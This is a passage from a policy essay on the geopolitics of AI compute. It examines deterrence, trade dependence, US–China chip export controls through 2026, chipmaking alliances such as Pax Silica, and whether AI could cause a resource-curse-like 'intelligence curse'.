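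Critics doubt that such a stand-off would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether countries can track one another's progress well enough. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are serving customers or training a dangerous new system. An advance in methods, like the one that let DeepSeek train a strong model cheaply, might go undetected. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

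*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, another LessWrong essay, argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and predicts that uncertainty will cause miscalculation. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports this worry. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can protect enough weapons to strike back, so neither gains by attacking first. MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, which gives every country a reason to hide, bury or disperse its own. Governments would also have to strike first, in response to a research project rather than an attack.

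In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that countries would be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a good reason to expect threats of sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect them to work, because a country close to superintelligence might think the prize worth the risk.

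Sabotage may also cause only a delay. A country whose data centre burns down still has its engineers, its chip suppliers and usually copies of its models, so its rival might have to attack repeatedly. Powell describes another way this situation can lead to war. If holding off a threat year after year costs more than trying to eliminate it once, a government may prefer to fight.

The United States could also threaten sabotage more effectively than China could. It hosts far more AI compute, spread over many more large sites, and has more capacity to fall back on if it loses some of them. After Iran's strikes on Amazon, most customers restored their operations elsewhere. China would have to destroy hardware at more sites to stop an American project than the United States would to stop a Chinese one. Cyberattacks could narrow the difference, since a flaw in widely used software might disable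 many sites at once. Without cyberattacks, the country falling behind in compute would be less able to carry out sabotage, even though it would have more reason to threaten it.

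## Dependence on trade and control of chokepoints

The United States and China are rivals in AI, but each also supplies the other. Chinese developers want American chips, and American chipmakers need rare earths from China. Some scholars expect this kind of dependence to keep the peace, and others see it as a source of power for whichever country depends less. A third group thinks dependence can push a country towards war once its leaders expect the supplies to stop.

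### War as the end of trade

The oldest view is that trade discourages war because war would end the trade. Countries that gain more from trading with each other therefore have more to lose by fighting. The economist Ludwig von Mises gave the example of a tailor who goes to war against the baker and must then make his own bread.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, call the evidence on whether trade makes war less likely "somewhat mixed". In the late 1990s, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that depended more on each other for trade were less likely to fight, but in 2002 Katherine Barbieri found no significant relation. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig offered a possible explanation for the disagreement in 2008. In their data, trade between two countries made war between them less likely,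 but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, because a country with many partners loses less by fighting one of them. If that is right, every substitute China finds for American chips weakens one of its reasons to stay on good terms with the United States.

### The power to stop trading

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that any government can stop its country's trade, so partners who would suffer from a stoppage have a reason to keep that government friendly. The government's power over them depends on how much more they would lose than its own country would, and on how long they would need to find another buyer or supplier.

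Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought about 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany also paid more than the world price for some goods, which made it harder for the sellers to switch to other buyers.

Two countries can depend on each other if they sell each other different things. Suppose that stopping American chip exports would do 30 units of harm to China and 5 to the United States, while stopping Chinese mineral exports would do 30 to the United States and 5 to China. Each government could then answer the other's threat with an equal one, and neither would have much power over the other until one found a substitute for the goods it imports.

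### Expecting to be cut off

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade pacifies only while states expect it to continue. A country that has built its economy around imports suffers more from losing them than if it had never had them, since it has to rebuild whole industries. With p as the chance that trade continues, his reasoning comes to

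expected value of trade = p × gains from trade − (1 − p) × cost of being cut off

If a country gains 20 while trade continues and loses 60 if it is cut off, the expected value of trade is 12 when the probability of trade continuing (p) is 90 per cent (18 − 6). When p falls to 60 per cent, the expected value is −12 (12 − 24), even though the two countries still trade as much as before. A government in that position may decide that it would be better to seize its own supply.

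Japan in 1941 is a natural test case for whether dependence on trade leads to war. The United States gave notice in 1939 that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap iron in 1940, and froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which stopped American oil exports to Japan. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in reserve. Its leaders decided to attack while the navy still had fuel, and to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

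Japan's dependence on American oil did not restrain it in the 1930s, so heavy trade is not enough to keep the peace. Copeland's account fits the timing better, since Japan attacked after its prospects of buying oil had collapsed. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the freeze that cut off its oil followed its move into southern Indochina. Japan might have regained its supply by withdrawing. Copeland argues that its earlier expansion was also partly a response to closing markets, after the Depression led other countries to raise tariffs. This is plausible but much harder to establish, because the army's ambitions in China could have led to the same wars. The case is strong evidence that an embargo can bring an attack forward, but weaker evidence that poor trade prospects made Japan aggressive in the first place.

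### Hubs that everyone has to use

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman analyze global networks rather than pairs of countries. Networks for payments, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to those that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

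SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, is an example of a chokepoint. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Iran hardly traded with the United States by then, so comparing what each country would lose if that trade stopped, as Hirschman did, would not have revealed Iran's weakness. Iran was vulnerable because its trade with other countries went through a hub that its opponents could control.

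China buys lithography machines from the Netherlands, but the United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American parts or technology, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Cutting off supply tends to weaken a country's power to do so again, because each cut-off gives other countries a reason to develop alternatives.

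### When inequality makes peace easier

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, two countries claim parts of the same resource. Each uses some of what it holds to arm, and then they either fight over the rest or agree how to divide it. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. If they agree, each turns its share into a different product and they trade, which benefits both. But an agreement covers only one period, so both countries have to arm again for the next, while the winner of a war does not.

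Peace lasts if war would be destructive enough, even if there is almost nothing to gain from trade. If war would be only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can still secure peace, and the gains are large when the two products are very different. Unexpectedly, if war would be moderately destructive and the products are similar, peace may last only if one country has much more of the resource than the other.

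This is because countries with equal resources spend more on weapons. In a simple version without trade, each country's share of the pool equals its share of the weapons. Two countries with 50 units of resources each would both spend 25 on weapons, for a total of 50. If one has 90 and the other 10, the smaller spends all 10 and the larger about 22, for a total of 32. A war that ended arming would save less in the second case, and the smaller country would have little chance of winning it.

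This seems to contradict Caselli and colleagues' finding that neighbours had more disputes when only one of them had oil. But the two studies concern different kinds of inequality. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, countries make weapons from the disputed resource, so a country with little of it is also militarily weak. A country without oil can still have a large army, and it then has both a motive to seize its neighbour's oilfield and the means to do so. Caselli and colleagues also left trade out of their model, and they tested it on real disputes, whereas Garfinkel and Syropoulos present only theory.

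In the model, inequality keeps the peace by making one side too weak to fight. China has far less compute than the United States, but the two countries are close to equal in the wealth and industry that produce weapons, so China's shortage of chips does not have this effect. A war between nuclear powers would probably be destructive enough for peace to last with or without trade, but trade would still affect how heavily the two countries arm. In the model, they can do without weapons only if both gain enough from trading, so export controls could lead to more arming without ending the peace.

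### From chip controls to a truce

The dispute over chips since 2022 tests all four positions. The table shows what each mechanism implies for the main steps in the dispute. These implications are inferred from the theories and were not published as forecasts by their authors.

| Step | Trade pacifies | Unequal dependence | Trade expectations | Control of hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–24 | Lost sales restrain Washington | Washington trades access for concessions | China becomes more hostile | Washington recruits the countries that hold other hubs |
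| China's rare-earth controls, 2025 | Lost sales restrain Beijing | Washington gives ground where it depends on China | Each side prepares to do without the other | China copies American methods |
| Truce, from November 2025 | Trade recovers | It lasts until one side finds substitutes | It calms relations only if both expect renewal | Both keep their controls ready |
| US remote-access rule and bills in Congress, late 2026 | Washington holds back to protect the truce | China uses minerals to resist | China trusts American supply even less | Washington watches and cuts off cloud customers |

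In October 2022 the US government stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other affected countries had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue. The prospect of lost sales did not deter the government, perhaps because companies bore the losses, not the officials who made the decision. Hirschman's mechanism does not fit well either, because the government was not asking China for anything in return. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said a few weeks before the controls that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Farrell and Newman's account of chokepoints fits best. The American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese companies had sold China similar machines instead, and both countries'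 governments added restrictions of their own in 2023.

China responded in 2023 by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China responded much more strongly than before by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of rare-earth magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. In July the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. Hirschman's argument explains this episode better than the others, with the United States as the dependent party.

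In October 2025 China announced export controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long used the same kind of rule on foreign products for chips. China set its threshold at only 0.1 per cent of a product's value and said it would examine exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

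Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in South Korea a few weeks later, and China paused the October measures for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force, including those for dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strongest magnets.

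The loss of trade did bring both governments back to negotiation, as the optimists about trade would expect, but trade in AI chips barely recovered. In May 2026 the US government granted licences for sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20, and these made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Copeland's theory suggests an explanation, since a company that has repeatedly lost its supply has good reason not to rely on the same supplier. Beijing had also been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, partly to protect Huawei, so sales might have been low even if buyers had trusted the United States.

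### The remote-access rule and the bills in Congress

China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months on 9 November 2026, one day before it was due to end. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no further details.

Ten days later, a US rule took effect that closed a large gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

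*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. The rule also covers other countries under American arms embargoes. The same applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

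"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, a tiny fraction of what Stargate UAE's first phase will have. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting one large rental among many sites. Developers can still rent enough to run a modest service or train a small model, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

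The rule uses both powers that Farrell and Newman describe. A cloud company must find out who its customers are and who owns them, and then refuse some of those customers. The rule also applies to a data centre in Malaysia with an operator from Singapore, which shows why the location of chips can matter little.

China did not end the truce in retaliation. On 24 November, after another summit between Trump and Xi, it extended a separate suspension of its curbs on mineral exports to the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) says the suspension had been due to expire three days later. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation.

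That restraint is consistent with the view that trade promotes peace, but the new deadlines, 10 and 27 January 2027, are only weeks away, and China can wait to see what Congress does before responding. A government that wanted to persuade American buyers to rely on Chinese minerals would have offered more than two months. Copeland's reasoning implies that such short promises should do little to calm either side.

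Three bills were close to joining the annual defence bill in early December:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to carry a means of tracking their location, and exporters to report any that someone had diverted.
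- **The MATCH Act** would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. According to Faisal, his was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package.

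These bills differ from the earlier controls in who can lift them. Trump has treated chips as something to bargain with, and Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, complained that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". A ban in law would remove some of a president's power to bargain over chips. It would make the American threat more believable but make a promise to lift restrictions less believable, and Copeland's theory implies that the second effect is the dangerous one. Beijing had already objected when Congress took up the measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

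Roll Call reports a different objection from industry groups. They argue that tracking would make foreign buyers think that the US government controls American technology and that they cannot trust it. The groups have an obvious interest in selling chips, and Anthropic was an exception among the large AI companies. Still, Farrell and Newman's theory predicts the same reaction to any hub whose owner uses it too often.

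The events of these four years support the theories of unequal dependence and of hubs better than the simple claim that trade promotes peace. Both governments gave up profitable trade to hurt the other, and each backed down mainly where it was more dependent. Copeland's theory explains why buyers and suppliers on both sides have lost trust, but its claim that such distrust makes war more likely is unconfirmed, because China has not used force over chips. Trade may not explain the absence of war, since nuclear weapons give both countries a stronger reason for restraint.

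### How far the controls have slowed China

China is short of compute. It has a small share of the world's total, and Huawei's chip output is low. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

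The effect on the models themselves is smaller. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly catch up with the best closed ones within months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

If a country's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new chips have, America's sevenfold lead equals a little over two years of growth (2.5² = 6.25). By this rough calculation, Chinese developers are about two years behind in compute, but they are only months behind in model capability. Better methods, rented chips and distillation could all help explain why the capability gap is smaller. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train models, which could be another reason.

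Two of these remedies may now become less effective. The remote-access rule targets rented chips. Späth adds that the rubber band depends on a contest between companies that want to protect their best models and others that try to copy them cheaply. The evidence up to 2026 therefore shows the effect of controls with large gaps, and may understate what tighter controls would do.

There is also good evidence that the controls have encouraged substitutes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That gave Huawei customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine had not yet made working chips, and people involved thought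 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, from 2015, set targets for replacing foreign chips. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the government. Before the controls, an AI developer that could buy Nvidia's chips had no reason to accept worse ones for the sake of national policy, and Huawei had trouble finding the customers it needed to improve its chips.

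The two effects also work at different speeds. A ban reduces the supply of chips within months, while a rival chip industry takes a decade or more to build. Controls can therefore slow China in the 2020s but leave the United States with less influence over it in the 2030s. Whether that is a good exchange depends mostly on how valuable a lead in AI is during the next few years. That value also determines whether a shift in power could be sharp enough to motivate a preventive war.

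### Pax Silica and alliances of chipmaking countries

A handful of governments can coordinate most of the supply chain because so few countries hold its important stages. Pax Silica is an attempt to do this. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists its seven founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among them, despite the importance of TSMC and ASML.

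In principle, a coalition like this could keep peace among its members, as von Mises described. If each of five countries holds a stage that nobody else can supply, any of them can stop production for all five, but would lose its own chip supply too. But the members are not equal. An American company designs almost every AI chip they use, and Späth argues that only the United States and China can realistically secure every stage for themselves. The others can only choose between forms of what he calls "managed dependency". He points out that a country can buy oil from many sellers, while several stages of AI have only one or two suppliers.

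So far Pax Silica has shared projects more than compute. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of it, called it a "two-way street" in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). Helberg's examples were a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines. The United States and nine partners have since signed a further declaration, and there is a proposal for a $250 million fund, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The fund would equal about 3 per cent of the cost of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

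Access also comes with conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that a draft American letter warned 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement on AI that they could not also join China's AI framework. A country that wanted to buy from both sides would have to choose one, and would lose the bargaining power it had with each from being able to turn to the other.

Membership does not guarantee chips either. The rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the seven founders, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The US government cited the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exemption, as Morrison Foerster explains, so Singapore can still host large numbers of chips, most easily if American companies own them. The MATCH Act would also put pressure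 on friendly countries, and the Dutch government has objected to it on ASML's behalf. Both measures fit Hirschman's account of trade as a source of power, although the United States uses its power as a seller, whereas Germany used its power over Bulgaria as a buyer.

Some proposals go further than Pax Silica. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure the AI supply chain, deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking machines, and gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support, until its last opponents preferred joining to holding out. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that a race for such a lead would probably end with AI that nobody could control, so no coalition would win.

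Amodei's plan combines sharing with exclusion, and its success depends on which comes first. Countries outside the coalition would see it gain a decisive advantage before they learned whether it would keep its promise to share. A small country with no hope of building frontier AI may still find the offer better than any alternative. But China would have good reason to doubt it, because the plan creates the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

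A coalition could make the promise more believable by sharing something it could not take back. It could release model weights, or it could let members have chips in their own territory and under their own companies' control, though chips stay useful for only a few years. Rented access would help least, since the November rule shows how quickly a supplier can withdraw it. But sharing weights or chips gives away more leverage than renting does, so the governments best placed to share them have a reason to prefer renting.

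## Resource income and the behaviour of rulers

Theories about trade and chokepoints treat each country as a single decision-maker. But income from a resource can also change who has power inside a country, and so how that country treats its neighbours. The best-known claim of this kind is the political resource curse, which holds that oil and mineral wealth helps undemocratic rulers stay in power. (Economists use the same name for the separate claim that resource-rich countries grow more slowly.)

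### Living on oil instead of taxes

A rent is the income from controlling something scarce, minus the cost of supplying it. A barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 earns a rent of $60. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its money from rents that foreigners pay, and few of its people do the work that earns those rents.

A government with large rents can tax its citizens lightly or not at all. It then depends less on their work and cooperation, and people who pay little tax may be less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money. Rulers can also use rents to buy support, keep independent organisations from forming and pay for police and soldiers.

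In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this chain on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its fuel and mineral exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. He also accounted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's own past score. He estimated that oil exports worth about 45 per cent of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in 1995, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming earns little rent and employs many people.

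The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people found an oil field and began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross also tested whether taxation explains the link between oil and democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Taxation therefore seems to be a fairly small part of the explanation. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years.

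### Whether oil causes dictatorship

Oil may be common in countries that would have been undemocratic without it. Ross reports in a footnote that when he gave each country its own baseline, as Caselli and colleagues did in their study of border disputes, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on the objection that weak institutions might both keep a country undemocratic and stop it from developing other industries, leaving it reliant on oil. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found that oil income did not make countries less democratic, and in some results it went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and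 to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that a country with oil can become more democratic and still be held back by its oil, if similar countries without oil democratise faster. They also argued that most of the period since 1800 provides little evidence about the theory. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few Western companies took most of the rents from poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. According to one study they cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

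The timing fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross still found that oil had a negative effect on democracy in this later period when they gave each country its own baseline.

The size of the effect is much less certain. On a scale of 0 to 100, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross also concede they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

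Oil probably helps dictators survive once their own governments collect the rents, but there is little evidence that it usually turns democracies into dictatorships. This claim is narrower than the one Ross began with, and the evidence best supports it. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that reach the same conclusion.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway exported more oil and gas relative to its economy in 1995 than Iran had in 1983, according to Ross's figures, and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years before it found oil, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Its government saved much of the income in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about AI, cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became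 less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway was also fairly rich, so its income might have protected it. Botswana is a better test of institutions because it was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966. De Beers found a huge diamond deposit there the following year. By 1995 Botswana's mineral exports equalled 35 per cent of its GDP, the highest share in Ross's data. His estimates imply a loss of about 1.6 points, but Botswana kept holding competitive elections. Its chiefs had long consulted their people in public assemblies. The new parliament also gave the national government control of minerals before the diamond money arrived, so the regions had less to fight over.

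These are two success stories, and institutions do not protect a country for ever. Venezuela was a democracy for decades while it depended on oil, and Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil money may have helped to pay for that democracy. It later became a dictatorship. The same party ruled Botswana for 58 years, until it lost the 2024 election and gave up power peacefully.

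### Oil money and aggression

A ruler who does not need taxpayers may also find it easier to start a conflict abroad. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calls this petro-aggression. The attacker is the country that already has the oil, unlike in a war to seize it.

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, studied militarised disputes between 1945 and 2001, defining a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are at least 10 per cent of its GDP. Petrostates started disputes at a rate 94 per cent higher than other countries, but were the defending side only 30 per cent more often. If oil mainly attracted attackers, the second figure should have been larger.

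However, many petrostates have been peaceful towards their neighbours. Colgan argues that this is because oil matters mainly under revolutionary governments. He counted a government as revolutionary if its leader took power through armed force or a mass uprising and then transformed the country, for example by changing who owned property or the role of religion in the state.

People who win revolutions tend to be willing to take risks, and they often remove the institutions that could restrain them. Oil income then pays for weapons and for the support of people who might otherwise turn against a costly war. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years and gained little, lost a second war over Kuwait, and stayed in power until a foreign army removed him. Colgan found no case of a petrostate leader losing power because of an aggressive foreign policy. But oil exporters also lose money when a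 war interrupts trade. In Colgan's theory, the prospect of that loss roughly cancels the effect of oil on more cautious leaders.

In the book chapter *Quantitative impact of oil and revolution on conflict* (2013), Colgan reports that among states without much oil, revolutionary governments were about 1.5 times as likely as other governments to start disputes, while among petrostates they were about 3.5 times as likely. He also found no sign that oil causes revolutions.

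The interaction is large, but it is estimated from few governments. Colgan's data include 125 years of revolutionary rule in petrostates, and long-serving rulers such as Muammar Qadhafi of Libya each account for many of them. A few unusually aggressive leaders could therefore strongly influence the result.

Strüver and Wegenast, in *Ex oleo bellare?*, instead emphasise how much oil a country produces in total. They found that countries with high total production were more likely to start disputes, while production per person made no difference. This fits poorly with the idea that oil money frees rulers to take risks by letting them buy off citizens. If that were the main reason, Kuwait's rulers should be freer to take risks than Iraq's, because Kuwait has far more oil money per citizen, but Iraq has the larger army. Strüver and Wegenast think the pattern is better explained by military strength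 and by other countries' reluctance to punish a major oil supplier.

Both explanations can apply to the same country, since Iraq and Iran have had both large oil industries and revolutionary governments. Saudi Arabia helps to separate them because it produces an enormous amount of oil but is a conservative monarchy. In 2010 Colgan could fairly describe it as relatively peaceful abroad, but in 2015 it began a long bombing campaign in Yemen, and Western governments kept selling it weapons. This fits Strüver and Wegenast's account better than Colgan's, although it is only one case.

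### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to most countries what oil did to some. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. AI and robots become able to do almost all work, including that of soldiers and officials, more cheaply than people can.
2. The income goes to a few companies, to the owners of things AI needs, such as chips and land, and to the governments that tax them.
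3. Governments and companies invest in people mainly because people earn them money or could threaten their power.
4. Once people can do neither, nothing else makes the powerful look after them.

The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

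Drago and Laine expect the resource curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to educate people for other work. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. One objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may be unable to pay them, and that a government with no use for educated workers may not fund schools.

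In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also considers a future in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

Competition could prevent AI companies from earning large rents. Suppose an AI service costs 20 to supply and is worth 100 to the customer. A company without rivals could charge almost 100 and earn a rent of nearly 80. If several companies offered equally good services, the price would fall towards 20 and the customer would keep most of the benefit. Leading models already lose market share within months. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, therefore proposes making AI available to everyone.

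This is a good objection to the second premise, but workers could still lose out. The customer who keeps the 80 may be a company that has replaced its staff. Competition between AI developers could also shift the rents to whatever remains scarce, such as chips or electricity.

Voters could use the power they have before the change to secure a share of AI income. Norway shows that this can work with oil, and Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary. But about 70 per cent of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, so its citizens have never had to rely on their votes alone. No country has tested whether voters keep their influence when the government needs neither their work nor their taxes.

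The threat of revolt also gives citizens leverage over rulers. Drago and Laine discuss Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to survive. Drago and Laine respond that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

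Ross's evidence on taxation offers less support for the intelligence curse than it may seem. His measure combined taxes on companies with taxes on people, so it cannot show whether a government funded mainly by company taxes becomes less accountable. A government also has to bargain with companies that pay most of its taxes. It may depend more on AI companies as it depends less on citizens, whereas an oil state that owns its wells depends on neither.

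If the premises did hold, the danger could extend to other countries. A ruler with AI weapons would need fewer citizens to fight or pay for a war, so fewer people could punish the ruler for starting one. Colgan's findings suggest that this effect would be strongest under leaders who already wanted to take risks.

### Whether a host can live on compute

The government of an oil state usually owns the oil, but a country that hosts foreign-owned data centres mainly sells electricity and land. Most of the rents therefore go to others, and much of what the host receives only covers its costs.

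By a rough calculation, a host country may earn little from selling electricity to data centres. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 7 cents each, these would bring in about $610 million, as much as 24,000 barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in the Emirates would bring in as much as about 120,000 barrels a day, while the country was producing more than 3 million barrels a day before the war with Iran. Most of the price of Gulf oil is also rent, whereas the electricity company has to pay for fuel and power stations.

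A country could earn more by owning the chips and renting them out. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks what it would take to become an "AI oil state" this way. A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 per cent of world production. With a similar share of compute, a country could earn rental income and influence the world price. It could also supply a large economy that suddenly realised it was short of AI, as Qatar supplied gas to Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine. A cut in supply would hurt customers at once, because they have no stocks of AI output.

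Very few countries are likely to get that far. Writing after the Emirates' 2025 deal for American chips, Leicht thought they might have 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and eventually 5 to 10 per cent of world supply. He expected the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together to reach perhaps 2 per cent. The Emirates have progressed more slowly than he suggested. The first phase of Stargate UAE has room for only about 0.6 per cent of the compute in use worldwide in July 2026.

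Even a country that owns many chips would have to keep importing them. Leicht argues that the lasting advantage of a country like the Emirates is therefore its ability to get chips running quickly and cheaply while other countries struggle to get permits and electricity. This advantage brings in income, but the country would lose that income if customers built elsewhere, and Iran's attacks have made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Leicht thinks most other governments are buying too few chips to influence the market and have no clear plan for using them.

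### Oil concessions and "sovereign AI"

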